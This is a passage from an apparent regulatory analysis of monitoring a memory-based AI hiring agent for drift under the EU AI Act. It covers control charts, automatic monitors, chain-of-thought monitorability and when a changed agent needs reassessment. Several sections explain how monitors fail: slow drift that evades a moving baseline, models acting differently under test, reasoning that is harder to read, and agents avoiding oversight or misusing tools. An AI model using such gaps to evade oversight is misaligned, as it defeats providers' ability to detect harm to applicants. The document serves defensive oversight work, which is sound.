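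Variation between runs is a problem for the plan's monthly test, in which the agent ranks the same 500 applications and the provider acts if agreement with expert recruiters falls two points below the baseline. Several of the coding agents had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. If the hiring agent varies as much, a single run will fall at least two points below a single baseline run about one time in six even if the agent has not changed, and the provider could not tell such a fall from real drift.

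Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing several independent runs and calculating how many are needed to detect the expected change. If the provider averaged ten runs for the baseline and ten for each monthly test, it could lower the threshold to 1.5 points and expect a false alarm in about one test in 80. Results may vary less for ranking applicants than for programming. They may also vary more, because the coding agents kept their whole conversation in view, whereas the hiring agent works from summarised notes. The provider should therefore measure its own agent's variation first.

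An agent's results on the same office task can vary a great deal between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. The variation was greatest in tasks that involved several applications, where each decision gives the runs another chance to diverge. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which used 64 trials per question, lists other sources of variation, such as ambiguous instructions, tool errors and delays in outside systems.

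An analyst therefore cannot conclude from one strange ranking that the agent has changed. The analyst should repeat the task several times with the saved inputs, and do the same with an older version if one is available.

### Control charts

A control chart is a standard way to decide when a varying measurement has moved too far. The provider calculates the measurement's average and standard deviation over a period when the process worked properly, then sets limits on either side of the average, commonly three standard deviations away. It investigates any result outside these limits.

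For the hiring agent, the measurement could be the gap between the shortlisting rates of younger and older applicants, calculated every four weeks. If the agent shortlists 20% of each group, the gap will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points, so the limits are just over one point from zero. The plan's one-point threshold is in effect a simple control chart.

Comparing each four-week result with a threshold detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the true gap is two points, the first result will almost certainly exceed the threshold. If it is half a point, only about one result in 13 will, so the provider will wait about a year on average, by which time about 1,000 older applicants will have lost a place on a shortlist. A cumulative sum chart is better at finding small, lasting changes. Every four weeks the provider subtracts a small allowance,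 here 0.18 points, from the gap and adds the rest to a running total, which never goes below zero. The provider investigates when the total passes 1.4 points. This would detect the half-point gap after about 20 weeks, with a similar rate of false alarms.

Choosing a baseline is harder. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, kept memories and exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. When the chart's limits were fixed at the start, it gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 rounds removed most of these alarms.

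The researchers then made one agent give bad answers. When its rate of bad answers rose to the full 75% within ten rounds, the recalculated chart clearly detected the change. When the rise took 800 rounds, the chart's limits shifted with it and the results stayed mostly inside them, even though the other agents' accuracy suffered a lasting drop. Helm and colleagues also proved that, for any chart with this kind of moving baseline, a sufficiently slow attacker can cause substantial harm without being detected. They conjecture that the same trade-off between raising false alarms about legitimate learning and missing slow changes applies to every monitor.

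The evidence comes from simulations, and for the repeated trials the researchers replaced the language model with a simpler function. But the weakness follows from the arithmetic and does not require an attacker. Suppose the hiring agent's age gap grows by 0.1 points every four weeks and the provider compares each result with the average of the previous six. The latest gap will be only about 0.35 points above that average, however large it gets. After two years the gap will have grown by 2.6 points, and the chart will probably have given no alarm. Measured against a fixed baseline, the increase would pass one point within about a year.

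The provider should therefore use a fixed baseline for anything that should not change, such as equal treatment of age groups. It can use a moving baseline for measurements that change for good reasons, such as the number of applications or the length of CVs.

A chart also doesn't show what caused a change. Besides the causes already described, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the document retrieval system and the policy on when the model should refuse a request. The chart does show roughly when the change happened, and the provider can compare that date with the changes recorded in its log.

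### Repeated test tasks

If the provider gives the agent the same tasks every time, differences between applicants cannot affect the result. This method works particularly well for detecting changes in a rented model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports more than four months of hourly checks on 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model. The researchers requested a single word or word fragment each time and tracked the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Checking one model hourly with this method would cost about $0.14 a year.

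*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, so even a slight change in the model tends to alter the output. The method detected changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. In one case, the supplier confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

Both studies used real commercial services, so the risk of a silent change is well established. The hiring agent's provider has good reason to run its 100 fixed questions every day, and it can afford to. But neither method shows whether the new model ranks older applicants lower, so the provider still has to run its full set of tests after an alarm.

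Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A provider that tests for a change every day at the 5% significance level will get about 18 a year from an unchanged model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, which accumulate evidence from one check to the next. With a suitable design, a provider that raises an alarm only when the accumulated value reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks.

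Fixed tasks also test only the situations that somebody included, and engineers may gradually tune the agent to these tasks without improving it elsewhere. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If every test starts with an empty memory, the tests will miss faults caused by stored notes. The provider should therefore replace part of the test set regularly and run some tests on copies of employers' real memory stores.

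### Comparison with a frozen version

The provider can also keep a frozen version of the agent, with its old prompt, memory and model, and run it on the same new applications as the current version, without acting on the frozen version's results. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the difference between successive versions by the share of requests for which they choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. It recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh set that reflects new conditions.

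A difference may be an improvement, so the measure mainly identifies cases for a reviewer to read. It cannot detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same, such as when both versions draft a rejection but only the new one mentions the applicant's age. Whether a difference is large enough to require a new conformity assessment is a separate legal question.

Testing both versions on the same people makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose that, of one week's 4,000 applicants over 50, the frozen version shortlists 800 and the current one 720. The versions disagree about 200 people, of whom 140 lose a place and 60 gain one. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large in fewer than one in a million comparisons. If the provider instead compared 800 shortlisted out of 4,000 in one week with 720 out of 4,000 in another, chance alone would produce a difference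 that large in about one in 45 comparisons.

The provider should first run the frozen version twice on the same applications. If the two runs give different results for 4% of applicants, a 5% difference between the frozen and current versions is not strong evidence of drift.

This comparison can also reveal changes that overall rates hide. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons than before. If the hiring agent still shortlists 20% of applicants but chooses different people, the overall rate stays the same, but comparing the two versions' decisions shows the change.

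However, a frozen version depends on the supplier, which may withdraw the old model, and it also becomes outdated. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, agents that did not update their memories soon answered only about 20% of the changing questions correctly, no better than chance. A frozen hiring agent that did not know about a new professional qualification would be a poor standard for judging the current agent.

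### Automatic monitors and their false alarms

Paying people to read 20,000 applications a week would be too expensive, so many companies will want to use software, often another language model, to look for failures. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misdirected or otherwise seriously wrong decisions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one application in 10,000 is a failure, there will be two failures and 19,998 good decisions a week. The monitor will flag an average of 1.8 failures and about 200 good decisions, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real.

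If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 34 hours a week. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too. The plan should therefore specify who reads the alarms and how many that person can handle. To produce as many real alarms as false ones, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good case in 11,000.

Such a monitor is still useful for choosing what to read. A reviewer will find 1.8 failures on average in 202 flagged cases, compared with 0.02 in 202 random ones. If a second check of the flagged cases had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave about 1.6 real failures and two false alarms a week. But two monitors built on the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different method, such as comparing what the agent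 reported with the email server's records.

The number of alarms is a poor measure of drift. If the failure rate doubles, the expected number of alarms rises from about 202 to 204 a week, while chance alone often moves it by 14 or more. If applicants adopt a new CV style that raises the monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%, the provider will see 40 extra alarms a week although the agent has not changed. The provider can track a trend only by counting failures that a person has confirmed, and at two a week a trend will take months to appear.

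The provider also has to find out how accurate its monitor is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built an automatic monitor to detect models cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The hiring agent's provider could plant 100 known failures in copies of old tasks. If the monitor caught 90 of them, its true detection rate for failures of that kind would probably be between about 83% and 95%. The provider still wouldn't know the monitor's detection rate for other kinds of failure.

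Published accuracy figures need similar care. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.92 for a drift detector meant for agents in commercial use, meaning that the detector rated a deviating prompt above a normal one 92% of the time. The researchers wrote the 100 test prompts and acknowledge that real prompts may differ. A test set of this size also cannot establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if all 100 prompts had been normal and the detector had flagged none, its true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, or 600 false alarms a week for the hiring agent.

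A language model can also grade every ranking or letter, which is useful when no exact rule exists. These AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and the order of two answers can affect which one they choose. They may also have the same biases as the agent, particularly if both use the same model. A judge that favours applications written with a certain AI tool, as some AI evaluators do, will grade an agent with the same bias favourably. If the judge's supplier updates its model, the grades may change even though the agent has not.

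The provider should therefore keep the judge on a fixed version, vary the order of the answers and regularly test the judge on cases that experienced recruiters have graded. Companies seem cautious about relying on automatic judges. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined 20 case studies with a survey of practitioners, 74% of agents in use depended mainly on human evaluation. The hiring agent handles too many cases for people to realistically grade more than a sample, so the judge should help choose the sample, and people should make the final decision about a suspected failure.

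### Evidence on drift in agents

The best documented case of a deployed agent getting worse is that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. Users complained for about six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the product and found that the API, through which customers access the model directly, was unaffected. According to LeadDev, the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on 4 March. A bug introduced on 26 March made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session, and an instruction added on 16 April limited its text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

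InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not fit a single pattern. Anthropic acknowledged that its own use of the product and its tests did not at first reproduce the problems. mcp.directory's *Why Claude felt dumber in early 2026* notes that the memory bug appeared only when someone resumed an idle session, so tests that start fresh sessions would miss it.

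This evidence comes from a company with far more expertise than most providers of agents. Asking the underlying model questions every day would have revealed nothing, because the model had not changed. The hiring agent's provider should test the complete product, including sessions that a recruiter resumes after a week. It should also break down its results by employer and feature, because a fault that lowers the shortlisting rate by five points at four of the 40 employers lowers the overall rate by only half a point.

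Research that claims to measure drift more generally is weaker. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures into a score between 0 and 1. Consistency of responses counts for 30% of the score, patterns of tool use for 25%, coordination between agents for 25% and behavioural boundaries, such as errors and human interventions, for 20%. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. Each score then covers a window of 50 interactions, and a score below 0.75 for three windows in a row counts as drift.

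Rath applied the index to 847 simulated workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, using synthetic labels for correct answers. The score fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. The success rate was 50.6% in drifting systems and 87.3% in stable ones, and drifting systems needed human intervention about three times as often. These figures mostly reflect the assumptions built into the simulation and are not evidence of how often real agents drift, although the paper's discussion sometimes reads as if the data came from real companies.

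The list of measures is still useful, especially those for the order of tool calls and the values the agent enters, but averaging them is a mistake for the hiring agent. Suppose the agent starts to filter applicants by graduation year, and the measure for tool values falls from 1 to 0. That measure makes up a third of the tool-use category, which has a 25% weight in the overall score, so a score of 0.94 would fall only to about 0.86, well above the alarm threshold. The provider would do better to give each measure its own threshold. Three of the 12 measures concern coordination between agents, which a single agent does not need, and none compares results for different groups of applicants.

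Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine real models on synthetic tasks and analysed 10,664 attempts. In one task, the agent had to make its own tool calls to follow a hidden chain of links. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with two or four steps, 67% of the time with eight and 27% of the time with 16. Most of the models are now old, so the exact rates matter little. Some of the paper's projections are also doubtful. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the power of eight is about 2%.

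More importantly, Mittal measured decline within one long task, whereas post-market monitoring is meant to detect change over weeks or months. The two are easy to confuse. If the hiring agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, it will complete a 12-step task without error about 89% of the time and a 16-step task about 85% of the time. If an employer added four steps to its interview process, the agent would therefore seem to get worse even though it hadn't changed. The provider should compare tasks of similar length, and check individual steps where it can, because Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error.

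### Reliance on visible reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, before they act. Monitoring this text could reveal a problem before it shows up in statistics, for example if a model writes "this recruiter prefers younger people". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended research into this method and investment in it alongside other safeguards, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

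The outlook has worsened since then. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over what their reasoning revealed as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models' reasoning would become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent. Better basic training improves their ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning, and some later training can increase their control over what they write. The study calls both abilities imperfect indicators of how well monitoring works.

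In December 2026, the UK institute reported a similar trend from its own tests of frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The finding concerns more than visible reasoning, because people and software also monitor an agent's actions and outputs. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

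The institute tested the most capable models, whereas a hiring agent may run on an older or smaller one. But the agent's provider will probably switch to a newer model within a few years, and a monitoring plan has to work for the agent's lifetime. A plan that treats the absence of suspicious reasoning as evidence of fair treatment could become less reliable with each update without triggering an alert.

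*Recursive Governance* suggests a more modest use, treating a large and lasting change in the agent's written reasoning as a reason to investigate. Unchanged text does not prove that the agent still decides in the same way. For the hiring agent, the main evidence should come from records that do not depend on its explanations, such as database queries, sent emails and shortlisting rates by age group. The reviewer who reads 50 complete tasks a month should look at the actions before the stated reasons, because a plausible explanation can make a bad filter look sensible. Before switching to a new model, the provider should also plant known failures and check that its monitors still catch them.

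## Deciding when a changed agent needs a new assessment

Once monitoring shows that the hiring agent has changed, its provider must decide whether the agent still meets the Act's requirements and, if not, how to correct it. The provider must also decide whether the law now treats the agent as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. An agent with a new language model may need a new assessment even if it meets every requirement. A bad note in the agent's memory needs correcting, but it is unlikely to make the agent a new system.

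### The test for substantial modification

The Digital Omnibus left the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The term means a change made after the system is on the market or in service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements in Section 2 or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

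It is unclear what "affect" means here, but it seems better to read it as covering any change that might alter compliance, not only one that ends it. On the narrower reading, providers would have to reassess only systems they already knew to be faulty. Recital 128 of the AI Act also supports the broader reading, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Suppose the provider replaces the ranking component and the gap between age groups narrows from 0.8 points to 0.3. The agent now treats applicants more equally, but the evidence in the provider's file describes the old component. On the broader reading, the provider needs a new assessment unless it planned the replacement.

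*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, proposes more precise criteria. Under these, a change would probably affect compliance if it added functions that create or increase risks, or significantly altered the system's performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The paper also proposes numerical thresholds for these criteria where feasible. The Commission still lists its guidelines on substantial modification as planned, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

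The European Commission's *Article 43* lets the provider carry out the hiring agent's new assessment itself, so the burden is smaller than it may sound. CERRE adds that EU product guidance does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not change. A substantial modification would also end the exemption from the high-risk rules for an agent that was already on the market before December 2027.

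### Changes determined in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they are sold. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV also requires the documentation to describe the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

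The hiring agent's model does not learn from its work, but the agent's notes change how it ranks people. The European Commission's recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits this kind of memory quite well. Quarterly retraining fits less well because engineers start it by hand. The provider can instead rely on the definition itself for retraining, since it excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned.

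It is harder to say how precise the description has to be. A description such as "The agent will learn recruiters' preferences" explains a mechanism but sets no limit. If that were enough, any provider could exempt all future behaviour with one sentence. CERRE holds that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. For the hiring agent, the provider could state that notes may cover location, languages and working hours but never age or a substitute for it. It could add that the gap between age groups must stay below one point and agreement with expert recruiters within two points of the baseline.

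CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. Testing a wide range of changes costs more at the start but avoids repeated assessments later.

### The Blue Guide and the assumption of a single event

The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding manual on EU product rules, has contained a test for software since its 2022 revision. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, a software change creates a new product if all three of these conditions are met:

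- The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- A company makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the second condition, so an update that only reduces risk could still be a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues find the third condition unclear for agents, because an installed agent can change its behaviour without anyone distributing it again. Article 43(4) largely removes that difficulty for high-risk systems, because it requires a new assessment even if the current deployer just keeps using the modified system.

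The definition, the exception and the Blue Guide test only work if somebody can compare a product before and after an identifiable change. An ordinary software update has a date, an author and a version number. But the hiring agent's memory changes every day at 40 employers, without anybody deciding to modify the agent. Usually no single note has a measurable effect on the rankings. The exception allows for gradual learning, but the provider has to set the limits of that learning once, before the sale. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

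Article 3(23) partly solves this problem. It refers to the initial conformity assessment, so the provider should compare today's agent with the one it assessed, not with last month's. Suppose three consecutive updates each lower the agent's agreement with expert recruiters by 1.5 points. Each update would pass a two-point limit if the provider compared it with the previous version, but together they put the agent 4.5 points below the version it assessed.

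CERRE does not treat this reading as settled. It suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. It also warns that the check would increase the compliance burden. For the hiring agent, the extra burden would be small because the provider already runs monthly tests against the original baseline.

### Three kinds of adaptation

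Nannini and colleagues divide changes in a running agent into three groups. One group, anticipated adaptation, includes choosing a tool from a documented catalogue, learning from the conversation within a session, and retrieving documents to answer a question. These changes are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them, and assessed their risks.

Continued learning changes the model or its decision rules after deployment, for example through further training on users' choices. It may count as a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it. The hiring agent's quarterly retraining is a form of continued learning.

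Emergent drift is the hardest group. It includes tool use that the provider did not anticipate, memory that gradually shifts the agent's behaviour across sessions, combinations of tools that take the agent beyond its documented uses, and strategies for avoiding oversight. For example, the hiring agent might begin to use an email tool, meant only for sending rejections, to search recruiters' old emails for opinions about applicants.

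The division between anticipated adaptation and emergent drift is useful, but where a change falls depends as much on the provider's preparation as on the technology. Nannini and colleagues place retrieved documents among anticipated behaviours and stored notes under drift, although both reach the model as text. A provider that designs a memory can foresee that it will accumulate inferences about recruiters. If the provider limits what the memory may contain and tests the effects, it has a good argument that changes within those limits are anticipated.

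### Whether untraceable drift keeps an agent off the market

From this analysis, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They argue that a provider must show that the agent stays within the limits of its assessment, which it cannot do if it cannot detect departures from those limits. Such a provider therefore fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, as well as the monitoring duty in Article 72.

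The paper describes this as the current legal position. It dates from April 2026, when the high-risk rules were not due to apply until August, so the description was premature even then. The Digital Omnibus has since moved the date for hiring systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, these rules do not prevent the sale of a hiring agent that drifts in ways nobody can trace. The postponement does not weaken the argument about agents sold after that date, because the definition of substantial modification and Article 43(4) have not changed.

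A more serious objection is that Article 72 requires only proportionate monitoring, and a small change at a single employer can take more than a year to detect. If "untraceable" covered every shift too small to measure, no agent could comply, and neither could many simpler systems. But proportionate monitoring still requires a provider to look for changes, especially when an agent rewrites its own memory and helps decide who gets an interview.

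It also matters whether "untraceable" means undetected or unexplained. By comparing the agent with a frozen version, a provider can establish that the rankings have changed even if it cannot reconstruct how. It can then suspend the ranking function while it looks for the cause. Nannini and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they argue that a provider cannot distinguish drift from ordinary variation unless it can replay the agent's choice of tools, memory updates and rules.

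The conclusion is strongest for an agent that keeps no usable record of its changes. If old notes are lost and nobody logs model versions, the agent probably fails Article 12 on the day of sale, whether or not it later drifts. Nannini and colleagues propose that all other providers should at least take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare it continuously with the assessed baseline, use automatic alerts when results pass set limits, and have a written procedure for applying Article 3(23). The hiring agent's provider can do all of this, so their argument rules out agents with memory only if they lack adequate records.

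### When an agent remains the same system

In a May 2026 paper on the identity of AI systems, Ferrario offers a way to judge gradual change without looking for a single event. He treats a system as the same over time if three things don't change: what it is designed to do, the requirements that define its proper functioning, and how well it meets them. The third is a "trustworthiness level", which summarises measures such as accuracy, fairness and explainability.

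This suits agents because it doesn't depend on their parts. A hiring agent with a new model could still count as the same system, while one with unchanged code could count as a different one if its memory had made it unfair. The provider needs only two measurements, one from the assessment and one from today.

The criterion is too strict, however, if applied literally. Agents' results vary between runs, so their measured levels will almost never be exactly equal, and the provider has to allow some tolerance. Like Rath's index, a single summary score could also hide a fall in fairness. In Ferrario's example of a hospital triage system, adding fairness constraints changes the system's identity unless the provider planned for them. Such a rule could discourage providers from making their products fairer. The criterion is therefore more useful for organising the evidence than for deciding a case.

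Ferrario also asks what makes two copies that exist at the same time the same system, and argues that the Act has no test of its own for this. The hiring agent has 40 copies with different memories. If employer 17's copy starts to disadvantage older applicants, the provider needs to know whether its evidence about the other 39 still holds. It would be sensible to inspect all 40 memories for the fault, but correct only the copies that have it.

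### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The most developed method of approving changes in advance comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, and expects to add support for a second brand of scanner. The process would be as follows:

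1. The company describes each planned modification. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, and they must keep the device within its intended use. "Support scanner brand B at the current accuracy" could qualify, but "improve over time" could not.
2. The company writes a protocol for making the changes. It covers how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against pass marks set in advance, release the update and inform users.
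3. The company assesses the benefits and risks of each modification, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Its authorisation then covers both.
5. When the company wants to make a planned change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission to the FDA and keeps a record. If it fails, the company does not release it. A change outside the plan, or to the plan itself, may need a new submission.

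This carries over well to the hiring agent's quarterly retraining, because the provider knows what it will change, controls the data and can test each version before release. Its plan could allow retraining on the latest 12 months of applications, as long as the new version stays within the limits for age groups and expert agreement.

This approach works less well for memory, because the agent can use a note as soon as the note is written, before anyone tests its effect. The provider could hold new notes in a queue and release them in weekly batches after a test. But ranking the 500 fixed test applications once for each of 40 memories would take 20,000 rankings a week, as many as the agent's real workload. Running each ranking ten times to allow for random variation would take 200,000. The provider could reduce this testing by checking every new note with software that blocks forbidden content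 and running the full test monthly on each employer's memory.

The FDA also reviews the plan and can reject one that is too vague, whereas the hiring agent's provider approves its own plan and has an incentive to set generous limits. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require that an outside body assess hiring systems, and it would have a good reason to do so if providers repeatedly wrote very broad plans.

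A plan also covers only one product. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system may now receive scores outside the range its own provider tested, and it may perform worse even though it has not changed. The same could happen to the hiring agent if the vendor of an interview chatbot recalibrated its scores. The provider's plan should therefore include checks on the data its agent receives from other systems as well as on changes to the agent itself.

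### When the supplier updates the model

If the company that supplies the language model replaces it, the hiring agent's provider has to decide whether to reassess the agent, and carry out any new assessment. Read literally, the European Commission's *Article 25* might put these duties on the supplier instead, because any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and a supplier that replaced the model behind its API without notice could seem to have done that. But the supplier would then be responsible for a hiring product it may never have heard of. The more sensible reading is that the supplier has changed its own model, and that the agent's provider remains responsible for what it builds on that model.

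Whether the update is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it. CERRE reaches this conclusion about a hiring tool whose vendor switches to a newer model that significantly affects accuracy. A provider's plan could allow a successor from the same supplier, with the same permissions, if it passes a fixed set of tests. Such a plan is weaker than one for retraining done by the provider, because the provider cannot describe a model that doesn't exist yet, and the tests may miss new behaviour. Unless the plan is very specific, the provider should assume that a new model requires a new assessment.

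The provider can test the new model's rankings, its treatment of age groups, its tool calls and its response to instructions hidden in CVs, but testing alone won't reveal what the supplier changed, which failures the supplier already knows about or when it will withdraw the old version. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The provider therefore has to secure this information through the written agreement under Article 25(4). The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers to high-risk providers, which could help a small company with little bargaining power.

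The provider should test the new model on saved applications before any employer uses it. Many companies instead send a few customers to the new version and compare the results. CERRE warns that this could count as deploying the modified system, which would trigger the rules on substantial modification. The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Employers would find it awkward to ask applicants to consent to an experimental ranking.

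If the supplier withdraws the old model after 30 days and the assessment takes 60, the provider will have to suspend ranking for a month or use another model. It could avoid this by also assessing a second supplier's model at the start. That would add considerably to the initial cost, but ranking is the main thing employers pay for.

### Corrective action and four worked cases

The duty to correct a system is separate from the duty to reassess it. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must act immediately, even without proof of harm. As appropriate, it must bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from further supply, disable it, or recall it from deployers who already have it. It must also inform distributors and deployers.

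If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem. It must inform the market surveillance authorities of the problem and the corrective action.

The table shows how both duties apply to four changes, assuming that the first assessment covered calendar connections and a limited memory, but not a different language model or decisions about existing staff.

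| Change | Effect on compliance or purpose | New assessment? | Corrective action under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New calendar tool with the same permissions as the old one | None expected; the provider confirms this with tests | No | None if the tests pass; if bookings fail, disable the tool, restore the old one and inform employers |
| New underlying language model | May change rankings, bias, security and explanations | Yes, unless a specific plan covers it | None if the new model complies; if it does not, restore the old model or disable ranking |
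| Accumulated memory | None of concern while notes and results stay within the documented limits; beyond them, may disadvantage some applicants | No within the limits; yes if the provider wants to keep behaviour outside them | Delete the faulty notes, test the agent again and inform the employers affected; disable ranking if the cause is unclear |
| Use for promotions | Changes the intended purpose and adds new kinds of data | Yes, before this use begins | Disable the promotion function until the responsible provider has assessed it; hiring can continue if unaffected |

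Whether the new calendar tool requires a new assessment depends on what it can access and how applicants must use it. If it also let the agent read the details of recruiters' appointments, the provider would have to reconsider security and data protection. If it required applicants to book through a phone app, fewer older people might complete a booking. CERRE lists new external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risk profile, so the first assessment should specify what a calendar tool may do rather than just permit "calendar tools".

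When the change is in the agent's memory, the provider can either undo it or assess it. Deleting the faulty notes should return the agent to the state the provider assessed, if repeat tests confirm it. An authority could still ask why the agent was outside its limits for several months. Article 20 does not expressly require anyone to reconsider the rejected applicants, because it concerns the system and not its past decisions. The provider should still tell each employer which vacancies were affected, because only the employer can reopen them.

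Using a hiring agent for promotion decisions is the clearest case for a new assessment. CERRE describes a retailer that reconfigures a hiring system to evaluate its own employees, using performance reviews and attendance records that the system was never trained or validated on. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. If the software company adds the function, it carries out the new assessment. If an employer adds it independently, the employer becomes the provider and must assess its version, with the software company's cooperation. The software company probably cannot rely on the exemption for providers that forbid changing a system into a high-risk one, because the hiring agent was already high-risk.

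CERRE's other variants are borderline cases. In one, an employer extends a tool assessed for entry-level retail jobs to every vacancy in the company. In another, it uses the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Both changes stay within recruitment, and the second alters neither the code nor the training data, but either could change who gets an interview. The hiring agent's provider can prevent most disputes by testing the full range of settings it offers and locking the rest. If it has tested cut-offs that shortlist between 10% and 30% of applicants, an employer that chooses 25% is using the agent as assessed.

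Repairs may also need a new assessment, because a new filter on the agent's notes or a stricter approval screen changes the system. The first assessment should therefore cover the repairs the provider is likely to make, such as restoring an earlier version, deleting notes or disconnecting a tool. The provider can then make these repairs on the day it finds a fault, without first working out whether they need a new assessment.

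## Reporting serious incidents

If a fault in an AI agent has led to serious harm, the provider must report it to the authorities, sometimes within two days, as well as repair the agent. A serious incident is easy to recognise when a machine crushes someone's hand, but much harder when a hiring agent slightly lowers thousands of applicants' chances of getting a job.

### What counts as a serious incident

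Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an AI system's failure becomes a serious incident if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four outcomes:

- death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is also irreversible;
- a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

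The type of serious incident a hiring agent is most likely to cause is an infringement of fundamental rights obligations. The EU's employment equality directive prohibits age discrimination in recruitment but allows differences in treatment that an employer can justify. The prohibition binds the employer, so the agent's provider has to judge whether its customers have broken the law, and may need to ask them how they justify the difference.

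The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to match the performance stated in the technical documentation. The draft's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime.

The limits in a provider's documentation therefore help determine what it must report later. If the documentation sets one percentage point as the largest acceptable gap between age groups, a gap of two points is a malfunction. A provider that documented no limit could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, although the draft also counts "unexpected system behaviour" as a malfunction. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague.

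### Who reports, to whom and when

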